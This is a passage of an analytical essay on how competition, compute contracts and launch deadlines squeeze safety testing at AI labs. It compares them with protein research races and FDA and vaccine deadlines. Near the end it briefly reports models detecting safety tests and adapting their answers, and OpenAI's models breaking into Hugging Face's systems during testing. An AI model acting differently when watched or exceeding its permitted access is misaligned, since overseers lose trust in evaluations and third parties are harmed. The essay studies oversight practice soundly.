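The experiment's biggest limitation is that every participant had a rival. The researchers acknowledge that they varied the risk but not the competition, so they cannot tell whether competition made anyone less safe. Unsafe moves paid more in every round regardless of the race, and some people might have chosen them just as often when playing alone. A simple follow-up would have some participants play alone, with the same payoffs and the same 100 units for passing a fixed finishing line.

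## Buying computing power before it is needed

In the online experiment, players could change their speed between rounds. An AI lab has less freedom, because the amount it can train next year depends on chips, buildings and power ordered long in advance. The pressure to be first can therefore affect a lab's purchases years before it affects a release date.

### Why the orders go in so early

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they use. One gigawatt could supply about 750,000 American homes, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), and is considered a baseline for training the next generation of models. A developer needs years to assemble that much capacity. Making an AI chip takes several months, or longer if the manufacturer must first add a production line. A large building usually takes one to three years, and the grid connection can take longer.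 In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies the data centres of northern Virginia, warned that big new sites there could wait up to seven years. Developers can avoid that queue by generating their own power, but by the end of 2025 GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had orders stretching into 2029.

A data centre can't open until its slowest part is ready. A lab that wants another gigawatt in 2029 may have to commit to it in 2026, before it knows what it will be training or how many customers it will have. Some projects are faster, such as xAI's Memphis data centre, which started up in about four months, but Meta's recent projects are more typical. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta will start paying rent on new data centres in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

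When compute is scarce, an early order becomes valuable. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that others were offering to buy Meta's compute at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". Buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to order sooner and to order more, which lengthens the queue for everybody else. Part of the early buyer's gain is therefore a loss to others, as with the second laboratory in the patent example.

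An early order also keeps chips away from rivals, at least until factories expand. This is probably a side effect of labs wanting the chips for themselves, not their main reason for ordering. Google supplies some of the chips Anthropic uses to train its models, even though those models compete with Google's Gemini, and Meta is considering selling compute to outsiders. A company trying to keep compute from its competitors would do neither.

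### How much to build when demand is unknown

In a September 2025 podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known argument for buying computing power early. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate" but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*). He argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans, is possible in three years and a company has planned its building around five, the company will be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

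Economists study decisions like this as the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller must order copies in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each unsold copy costs a little, and each customer turned away costs some profit. A lab deciding whether to build one more unit of capacity faces the same choice. If demand turns out to be higher than its existing capacity, the extra unit prevents a shortage. If not, the unit sits idle. The lab should keep building as long as

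chance of a shortage × cost of a shortage > chance of having enough × cost of idle capacity

and the two sides are equal when

chance of having enough = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + idle cost)

where both costs are per unit of capacity. If a shortage costs nine times as much as idle capacity, the lab should build until it has a 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90%, chance of having enough.

The table below gives a hypothetical example in gigawatts. The first two columns are a lab's forecasts. The third shows how many times as costly as idle capacity a shortage must be to justify building that much. The last shows the capital cost, based on S&P Global's estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given a figure about twice as high.

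| Capacity | Chance that it is enough | Shortage cost ÷ idle cost | Building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts | 50% | 1 | $50–60 billion |
| 4 gigawatts | 80% | 4 | $100–120 billion |
| 6 gigawatts | 90% | 9 | $150–180 billion |
| 10 gigawatts | 95% | 19 | $250–300 billion |
| 15 gigawatts | 98% | 49 | $375–450 billion |

At a ratio of nine, the lab builds 6 gigawatts, three times its median forecast of 2. There is then a 50% chance that at least 4 gigawatts will be idle. Building this much is good planning under the lab's assumptions, so empty data centres in 2029 would not prove that anyone miscalculated in 2026.

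Suppose the nine covers only lost sales, and the managers come to believe that a shortage would also make them lose their place at the frontier. If they value that place at another ten, the ratio rises to 19 and they build 10 gigawatts instead of 6. They spend at least $100 billion more, although their demand forecast is the same. If instead lost sales account for only four of the original nine and the fear of falling behind for the other five, a lab without that fear would build 4 gigawatts instead of 6.

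The same arithmetic shows how costly being late must be for Zuckerberg's argument to hold. If building early wastes $200 billion when superintelligence comes late, and there is a 10% chance that it comes early, then building early pays only if being late would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion. At a 25% chance, the figure is $600 billion. In the passage that Smith quotes, Zuckerberg gives neither a probability nor an estimate of what being late would cost. A figure of $1.8 trillion will be easy to accept for someone who already believes that the first to arrive takes most of the value, but not for someone who takes the record of ordinary pioneers seriously.

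On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg described a plan to "aggressively front-load building capacity" for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute for its existing business, and in the worst case it would build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it had. The premium that buyers were offering in July 2026 suggests that idle capacity would cost Meta nothing, since it could sell what it did not need.

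That evidence comes from a shortage, though. Meta would have spare capacity mainly when other companies did too, and the resale price would then be much lower. Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* that Zuckerberg called a collapse "definitely a possibility", citing the railways and the dot-com boom, when companies borrowed too much and demand faded. AI chips also age faster than railway track. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects its servers to last six years, so a chip that sits idle for two years has lost a third of its useful life.

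A company can limit this loss by ordering the parts of a data center at different times. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in July 2026 that for 2028 and later, Meta was preparing buildings and networks first and leaving decisions about servers until it knew more. A company that does this commits less money early than one would expect from the announced gigawatts, because chips make up most of the cost.

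Zuckerberg also pointed out that Meta would survive a collapse, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on continuing to raise money. A gigawatt of unused computing capacity could bankrupt a young lab, which should make it more cautious than Meta. But the lab's managers may not consider the full loss either, because in a bankruptcy the owners lose only what they invested, and lenders and landlords bear the rest.

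### What the biggest buyers are spending

Most of the money for AI data centres passes through four companies. Google and Meta train frontier models themselves, while Amazon and Microsoft mainly rent compute to others, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Fitzgerald puts their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

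| | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

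The companies' own results mostly confirm these numbers. Alphabet's accounts show $51.355 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The exception is Amazon, for which *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives $75.9 billion. That figure would bring the total to about $207 billion. The gap is probably because Fitzgerald counts finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). Amazon's figure also covers more than AI, including robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

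Microsoft had forecast spending more than $50 billion for the quarter, as Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, but it spent less because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. About three quarters of what it spent went on short-lived assets, mainly chips, according to 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*.

These companies used to pay for data centres easily out of their profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year after. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its business generated, and it raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares. A large European fine and a build-up of inventory contributed to the shortfall, along with AI. Meta's debt grew from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7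 billion nine months later. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company also plans a new class of stock to keep funding AI.

Capital expenditure leaves out what companies have promised to buy later. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity and other items such as video rights. That is more than four times Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026. The filing lists another $130.5 billion for data centre and energy leases that have not started.

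### How the labs pay for their contracts

OpenAI's plans are the largest of any independent lab. Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. The commitments included contracts worth $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. By February 2026, according to CNBC, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Such totals include both binding contracts and plans that a company can spread over more years or drop.

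Anthropic has spread its orders among several suppliers. It committed to use 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to S&P Global. In October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million of Google's chips, and a month later it agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. As part of that agreement, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Suppliers have helped OpenAI in a similar way. The chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips.

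A supplier that invests in a lab it sells to gets some of the money back as orders. This can be sensible if the lab succeeds, but it makes the supplier's sales a poor measure of demand in the wider economy. If the lab cannot pay, the supplier loses both its investment and the lab's orders.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied more on debt before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan to raise $20 billion through a separate company that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years, with the chips as security for the loans. Larger companies also lend their credit to smaller ones. Alphabet, as Rijo reports from its filing, has put $98.5 billion of guarantees behind data centres and power equipment that belong to others, so it must pay some of those bills if the tenants do not.

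### Bills that depend on the next model

A lab that has contracted for computing power in advance owes money on fixed dates whether or not its models sell. To make those payments, it needs its revenue to grow on schedule, which depends partly on customers preferring its model to competitors' models. Each release helps pay for the computing power already ordered, and the lab justifies ordering more by the hope of a better model to follow. A lab can enter this cycle because it wants to be first, but even if it later changes its mind, it will still have to hurry to pay its bills.

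Meta's statements partly fit this account. Zuckerberg told analysts in July 2026 that new AI capabilities appear every year or so and make new products possible, and Meta said in October that its Muse models would make money "once the revenue lines are at scale". It had released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, about a week before it reported negative free cash flow. The timing may be a coincidence and is weak evidence that Meta chose the date because of its debt, though executives do not normally disclose such a reason.

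Waiting can also cost less than the size of the contracts suggests. Suppose a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $27.5 billion, with 65% spent on servers that last six years and the rest on buildings that last twenty. It loses about $400 million in value over six weeks, before interest. But a lab that delays pretraining for that long can use the same chips to serve customers, who are already waiting during a shortage. Fixed bills therefore put more pressure on releases than on training, because a finished model earns nothing while it stays in testing.

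### Dividing compute between research, customers and safety

Research, safety work and serving customers compete for a lab's chips, and labs publish little about how they divide them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that "a substantial amount" of Meta's compute goes to training models "to be a leading lab", with the rest divided among its products. He called it foolish to sell all the compute for a short-term profit when Meta could use it to build intelligence.

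In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how humans could control AI much smarter than themselves. It announced a Superalignment team to do this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, which became a smaller share of its total as the company grew. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's compute had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2% of the 2025 figure. The promised share could be higher, because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

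OpenAI seems not to have kept even this smaller promise. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that it never received anything near 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not published a schedule or a way to measure progress, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise while it still mattered.

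Competition is only one possible reason. ChatGPT had far more users than OpenAI expected, and even a company without rivals might have given scarce chips to paying customers first. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" fits either explanation. Either way, a safety team is in a weak position because nobody outside the company is waiting for its results. A percentage of all compute, measured and published every quarter, would have been harder to erode than a fixed amount of 2023 chips.

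### Would customers have caused the spending anyway?

The simplest alternative explanation to first-mover pressure is that people want to buy more AI than companies can supply. Sales growth at the three big cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, supports this. In the third quarter of 2026, sales at Amazon's AWS grew 39.3%, which Amazon (2026) called its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Google Cloud grew 103%, although sales of Google's own AI chip systems contributed to this (Haranas, 2026).

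Executives also describe a shortage of computing capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said of new capacity that "customers are gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installs it. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." If the companies had been building mainly to beat each other, some of their data centres would probably be empty by now.

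鲍 reports that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight evenly matched frontier models within two to three years, with most businesses using several. This is even stronger evidence because Amazon is the biggest spender of the four, and Jassy apparently does not believe that one model will win.

The three cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the quarter, while their parent companies' capital expenditure was about $175 billion. The parent companies are building for expected growth as well as current sales, and some of that growth is under contract. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in signed orders, and Alphabet has one of $567.7 billion.

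Some of those orders come from the labs themselves. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. S&P Global attributes much of the success of Amazon's Trainium chips to Anthropic. The labs may be buying because they are afraid of falling behind, but to Amazon and Microsoft this is customer demand like any other. A cloud company can therefore respond sensibly to its orders and still be funding the race between labs.

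Meta has no large cloud business, so its reasons for buying computing power are easier to separate. *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Meta raised its spending forecast in April 2026, Li said "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs". Such underestimates weaken the charge that Meta recklessly overbuilt. But "needs" is a broad word, since a lab determined to lead will always find uses for more chips. Li attributed the underestimates to advances in AI and to Meta's own teams finding new projects.

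In July she said that Meta expects to have uses for its long-term capacity "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", but that being on the frontier would open new markets for which it "may need additional compute". On this account, better advertising and ordinary products would justify much of the building, and the ambition to lead adds to it. She gave no figure for either part, and she was talking to investors, who prefer to hear that the data centres will be useful in any case.

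Those investors do not seem to have pushed Meta to spend. Its shares fell sharply in October 2025 after Zuckerberg defended higher spending by saying "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). When Meta raised its spending forecast again in April 2026, its shares fell nearly 9%, partly because it had also lost users. Alphabet raised its forecast at the same time, and its shares rose more than 9%. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he can keep building when other shareholders object.

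A company's response to a fall in demand would be better evidence of why it buys chips than any statement made during a shortage. A company that builds for its customers would cut its orders soon after sales slowed, while one that fears being late would keep ordering for as long as it could borrow.

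## Research deadlines and the time left for safety testing

A lab that owes fixed payments for its data centres wants each new model out on time, and it often sets the launch date according to a competitor's plans. If the lab expects a rival to announce a model on 14 May, a launch on the 13th will get attention that a launch on the 20th would not. Customers choosing a supplier that month may also sign year-long contracts. The lab therefore picks the 13th and must fit its remaining work into the weeks before. Safety testing usually comes near the end, because testers need a nearly finished model.

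### What a fixed date does to testing

Suppose a lab is 30 weeks from its launch date and plans 24 weeks of training followed by 6 weeks of safety testing. Training seldom goes exactly to plan, since hardware fails and engineers have to restart runs. If the launch date can't move, every extra week of training is a week less for testing, so

share of testing time lost = training overrun × (planned training time ÷ planned testing time)

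where the overrun is a percentage of the planned training time. Here the multiplier is 24 ÷ 6, or 4.

| | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 24 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Training overruns by 10% | 26.4 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Training overruns by 20% | 28.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| Training overruns by 10% and the launch moves up two weeks | 26.4 weeks | 1.6 weeks |

With a 20% overrun, testers get about eight days. The release then goes ahead unless someone with the authority to delay it does so, and nobody at the lab has to decide that eight days is enough.

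The time testers have to find a problem that the lab can still fix before launch shrinks even faster. If it takes three weeks to train a dangerous behaviour out of a model and retest it, testers have three weeks to find it under the original plan. After a 10% overrun, they have about four days. If they find it on the fifth day, the lab must postpone the launch, remove a feature or release a model with a known fault.

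### Testing times since ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was the first big example of a launch setting the pace for rivals. Kevin Roose of the New York Times later reported that staff had put it together in 13 days, partly because OpenAI's leaders worried that competitors would release chatbots before its next model, GPT-4, was ready. Google had shown a chatbot model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". A month later the newspaper described internal Google slides about a "green lane" for faster fairness reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept.

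Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before its public release had called it "a pathological liar", and another had said its scuba diving advice could kill people. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

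ChatGPT's launch is the obvious reason for the change, since Google's technology had not suddenly become safer in December 2022. But the launch also showed Google how many people wanted a chatbot. A company that wasn't afraid of losing its place might have released one for that reason alone, though it probably wouldn't have chosen the day before a competitor's event.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited employees to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google, that safety staff had worked 20-hour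 days, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report, published in August, had rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", a level at which its rules permitted release.

GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because both the timing and the accounts of people involved suggest that competition shortened its safety tests. The case doesn't show that the short tests caused harm. A catastrophe was unlikely even with brief testing, because GPT-4o's abilities were not far beyond those of GPT-4, which had been on sale for a year. It is more worrying that staff seem to have learned the result of an important test only after the model was public.

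In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on testing for o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarises the report, which drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for dangerous behaviour from outside the company. They said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the reduction in testing time "a recipe for disaster".

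OpenAI disagreed that less time meant worse tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, the company cited automated tools and its testing of nearly final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". METR, an independent organisation that tested o3 before release, reported that it did the testing in a relatively short time and that more effort would probably reveal stronger abilities.

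Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to good reviews. About two weeks later, Sam Altman sent OpenAI employees a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives had overruled them. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in the works for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. Both accounts could be true, because a company can't train a frontier model from scratch in a few weeks but can shorten the last stage of work on one. The reports concerned product quality and did not establish that OpenAI had cut safety testing.

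Outside testers were still complaining in July 2026, when some told Axios that they had far less time than before, "in some cases just days instead of weeks" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often had to share one connection to a model, with capped usage, so they could not test it thoroughly even in the days they had. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testers depend on companies' goodwill for access and so "have to stay on their good side". That may make public complaints rarer than private ones.

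These reports are hard to combine into a trend. Outsiders had six months to examine GPT-4, which was an unusually new kind of system, before anybody had a competing product on the market. The week for GPT-4o was for OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks. Most of the numbers come from anonymous people who were unhappy enough to talk to a journalist. The reports do show that labs have repeatedly accepted very short tests near important launches. To learn how hurrying affects the quality of work, it helps to look at a field that measures quality.

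### What a race does to the quality of research

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A scientist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more patient modelling give a more accurate structure. Scientists upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected the X-ray data and when they submitted the structure. It also grades each structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the data can show and how well the model fits data not used to build it.

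Hill and Stein examined 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. They counted a protein as part of a race if a second team had already submitted the same structure when the first team's became public. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories met this test. The measure misses rivals who were further behind and scientists who hurried because they wrongly believed they had a rival.

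To get around this, they estimated how attractive each protein was before anyone had solved its structure. They used features such as the protein's species, its function and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often scientists would cite the structure. The table compares a protein near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th), for scientists in ordinary laboratories.

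| | Difference for the more attractive protein |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race | about 10% instead of 6% |
| Time from X-ray data to submission | about two and a half months less, out of 1.8 years |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Scientists therefore did their worst work on the proteins they most wanted to understand. Important proteins may be harder to solve, but this seems to explain only a small part of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. It also appeared among structures from the same senior scientist, so careless people choosing fashionable proteins doesn't fully explain it either.

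The most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, and had much less to gain from being first. They spent slightly longer on the more attractive proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more attractive, but less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between these groups and ordinary laboratories, 0.4 standard deviations in quality and more than four months in time spent, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the structural genomics groups may have been competing a little too.

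Nobody can make such a comparison for AI labs, and even this one has weak points. Structural genomics groups had different funding and working methods, and the calculation assumes that hidden difficulties affect both kinds of laboratory equally. The simplest comparison also showed practically no difference in quality between proteins that were actually in a race and other proteins, although the first group reached the database about five months sooner. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which their count of actual races captures poorly. When they used human proteins, which attract more competition, to estimate the effect of that threat, quality did fall. But the estimate implies that a race certain to happen would lower quality by 7 standard deviations, which is too large to believe. Human proteins may differ in some other way, or the effect may not grow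 in proportion to the threat.

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein avoids some of these problems. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Those with a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Their overall score for planned checks was 3.4% lower, and the drop was 5% to 10% for the most laborious checks, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found that those with a rival expected to finish sooner in every field it covered and planned fewer checks in most. Both surveys recorded only what people said they would do, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

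Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Each repeat usually means growing new crystals and starting over, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But speed also lets other scientists start using a rough structure sooner. For work that others can easily build on, a quick first version may do no harm.

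The penalty for finishing second was smaller than the hurry would suggest. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and that their papers received 21% fewer citations. In an earlier paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists how large they thought the penalty was, and the scientists were more pessimistic than the data justified.

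### Deadlines without a rival

A lab can also create a deadline by announcing a goal. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a livestream that the company expected to have AI that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and do more advanced AI research by March 2028. Altman added that OpenAI might completely miss these goals, and that he was announcing them because the public ought to know about them. A published target gives governments and competitors some warning, but it also gives thousands of employees and investors a date to measure the company by.

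OpenAI declared its first goal, a research intern, met on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the agents' successes in the previous six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's later finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models.

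Those figures are compatible with the declaration, because human interns need help too. But OpenAI set the date, wrote the definition and measured the results. When a date is fixed and the goal is vague, a company can meet the deadline by accepting a weaker version of the goal, just as it can meet a launch date by shortening a test. The September date does not appear to have overridden everything else, since OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer after its agents caused a security incident.

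The March 2028 target is more troubling. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. It has therefore set a date for the ability without setting one for the safeguards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki published an essay on the same weekend that OpenAI reported its progress, asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules. A company should be able to move its own target easily, but Pachocki evidently thinks that OpenAI would need others to slow down too.

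Drug regulation offers evidence on what deadlines do without a race, because only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve drugs for the American market. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and in return promised to decide on most applications by a set date. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, so patients got useful drugs sooner.

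In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals had begun to bunch up in the weeks before the review deadline. They then compared drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
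|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling a version of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or enormous. Difficult applications may also be the ones that take reviewers up to the deadline, in which case the drugs would have caused trouble anyway. FDA staff objected that the study's data contained errors and said they could not reproduce the result with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. They suggested this was because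 deadlines cut into the discussion at the end of a review.

Reviewers had no rival agency to beat, yet the deadline seems to have affected their decisions. If so, removing competition from AI development would not by itself protect the last weeks of testing, as long as labs kept promising models by particular dates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" to speed up reviews. Unlike an earlier deadline, which only makes the same reviewers stop sooner, adding reviewers increases the number of pages they can read in a month.

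### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

The American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines was under as much time pressure as any AI lab. The government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 and committed more than $10 billion to it, aiming to have 300 million doses by January 2021. A new vaccine normally took years.

Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another. A vaccine maker would normally wait for trial results before building a production line, because most candidates fail and the money spent on an unused factory is lost. The government took over that risk by paying several companies to make doses while their trials were still running. Pfizer was a partial exception. It developed its vaccine with its own money but had a $1.95 billion government order that depended on the FDA's approval. Companies also prepared for large trials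 while smaller ones were still under way.

To show that a vaccine works, researchers wait until enough volunteers in a trial have caught the disease, then count how many of them had received the vaccine. Enrolling more volunteers can shorten this wait. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people and reached 170 infections, 162 of them in the group without the vaccine. But if a side effect appears six weeks after an injection, researchers must wait six weeks to see it, however many volunteers they have.

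In October 2020 the FDA told Covid-19 vaccine developers to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency use. The White House had resisted the rule, which made a vaccine before the November election very unlikely. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November but waited until the 20th to apply, when it had the required safety data. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, less than five months after the main trial began.

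Overlapping the steps led to waste, and the programme did not prevent mistakes. The government had ordered up to 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, but the FDA never authorised that vaccine. In 2021 a Baltimore factory that was making two vaccines at once contaminated one with an ingredient of the other and ruined about 15 million doses. Hill and Stein note that AstraZeneca accidentally gave some trial volunteers half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure, and that scientists lost confidence in the results. Public money paid for faster manufacturing, where the worst outcome was usually waste, while a fixed rule protected the safety follow-up.

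AI labs could partly imitate the vaccine makers, who produced doses before approval. Labs already buy data centres early, and they can prepare the product, customer contracts and tests while a model is still training. But the government also reduced the pressure on vaccine makers to be first by ordering from several of them, so a company could still make money if it finished second. No one makes a comparable promise to AI labs. Vaccine doses can also be stored harmlessly until they are approved, which is not always true of an AI model.

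### What can run in parallel and what needs time

OpenAI's defence of short tests rests on the claim that more testing at once can make up for less time, which is true for some safety work. If a tester has a 5% chance each day of noticing a particular fault, one tester has an 88% chance of finding it in six weeks but only a 34% chance in eight days. Five testers working separately for those eight days have an 87% chance. If automated tests can do the work of four of them, eight days of testing is almost as likely to find the fault as six weeks with one tester.

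Labs can also start safety work earlier. They can write tests before training ends, try them on unfinished versions of the model, and secure the computers it will run on. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. A lab that does all this for months before a launch may know more about its model than one that starts six weeks before.

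There is a good argument against concentrating safety testing in the final weeks before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a smart model with bad aims would do damage "during training or internal evals already", and that outside testing should therefore start during training. OpenAI says it has since moved safety work earlier and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company also promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but named no partner and set no terms of access. Until outside groups have that access, they depend on the last few days before release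 for their tests, however much testing the lab has done itself.

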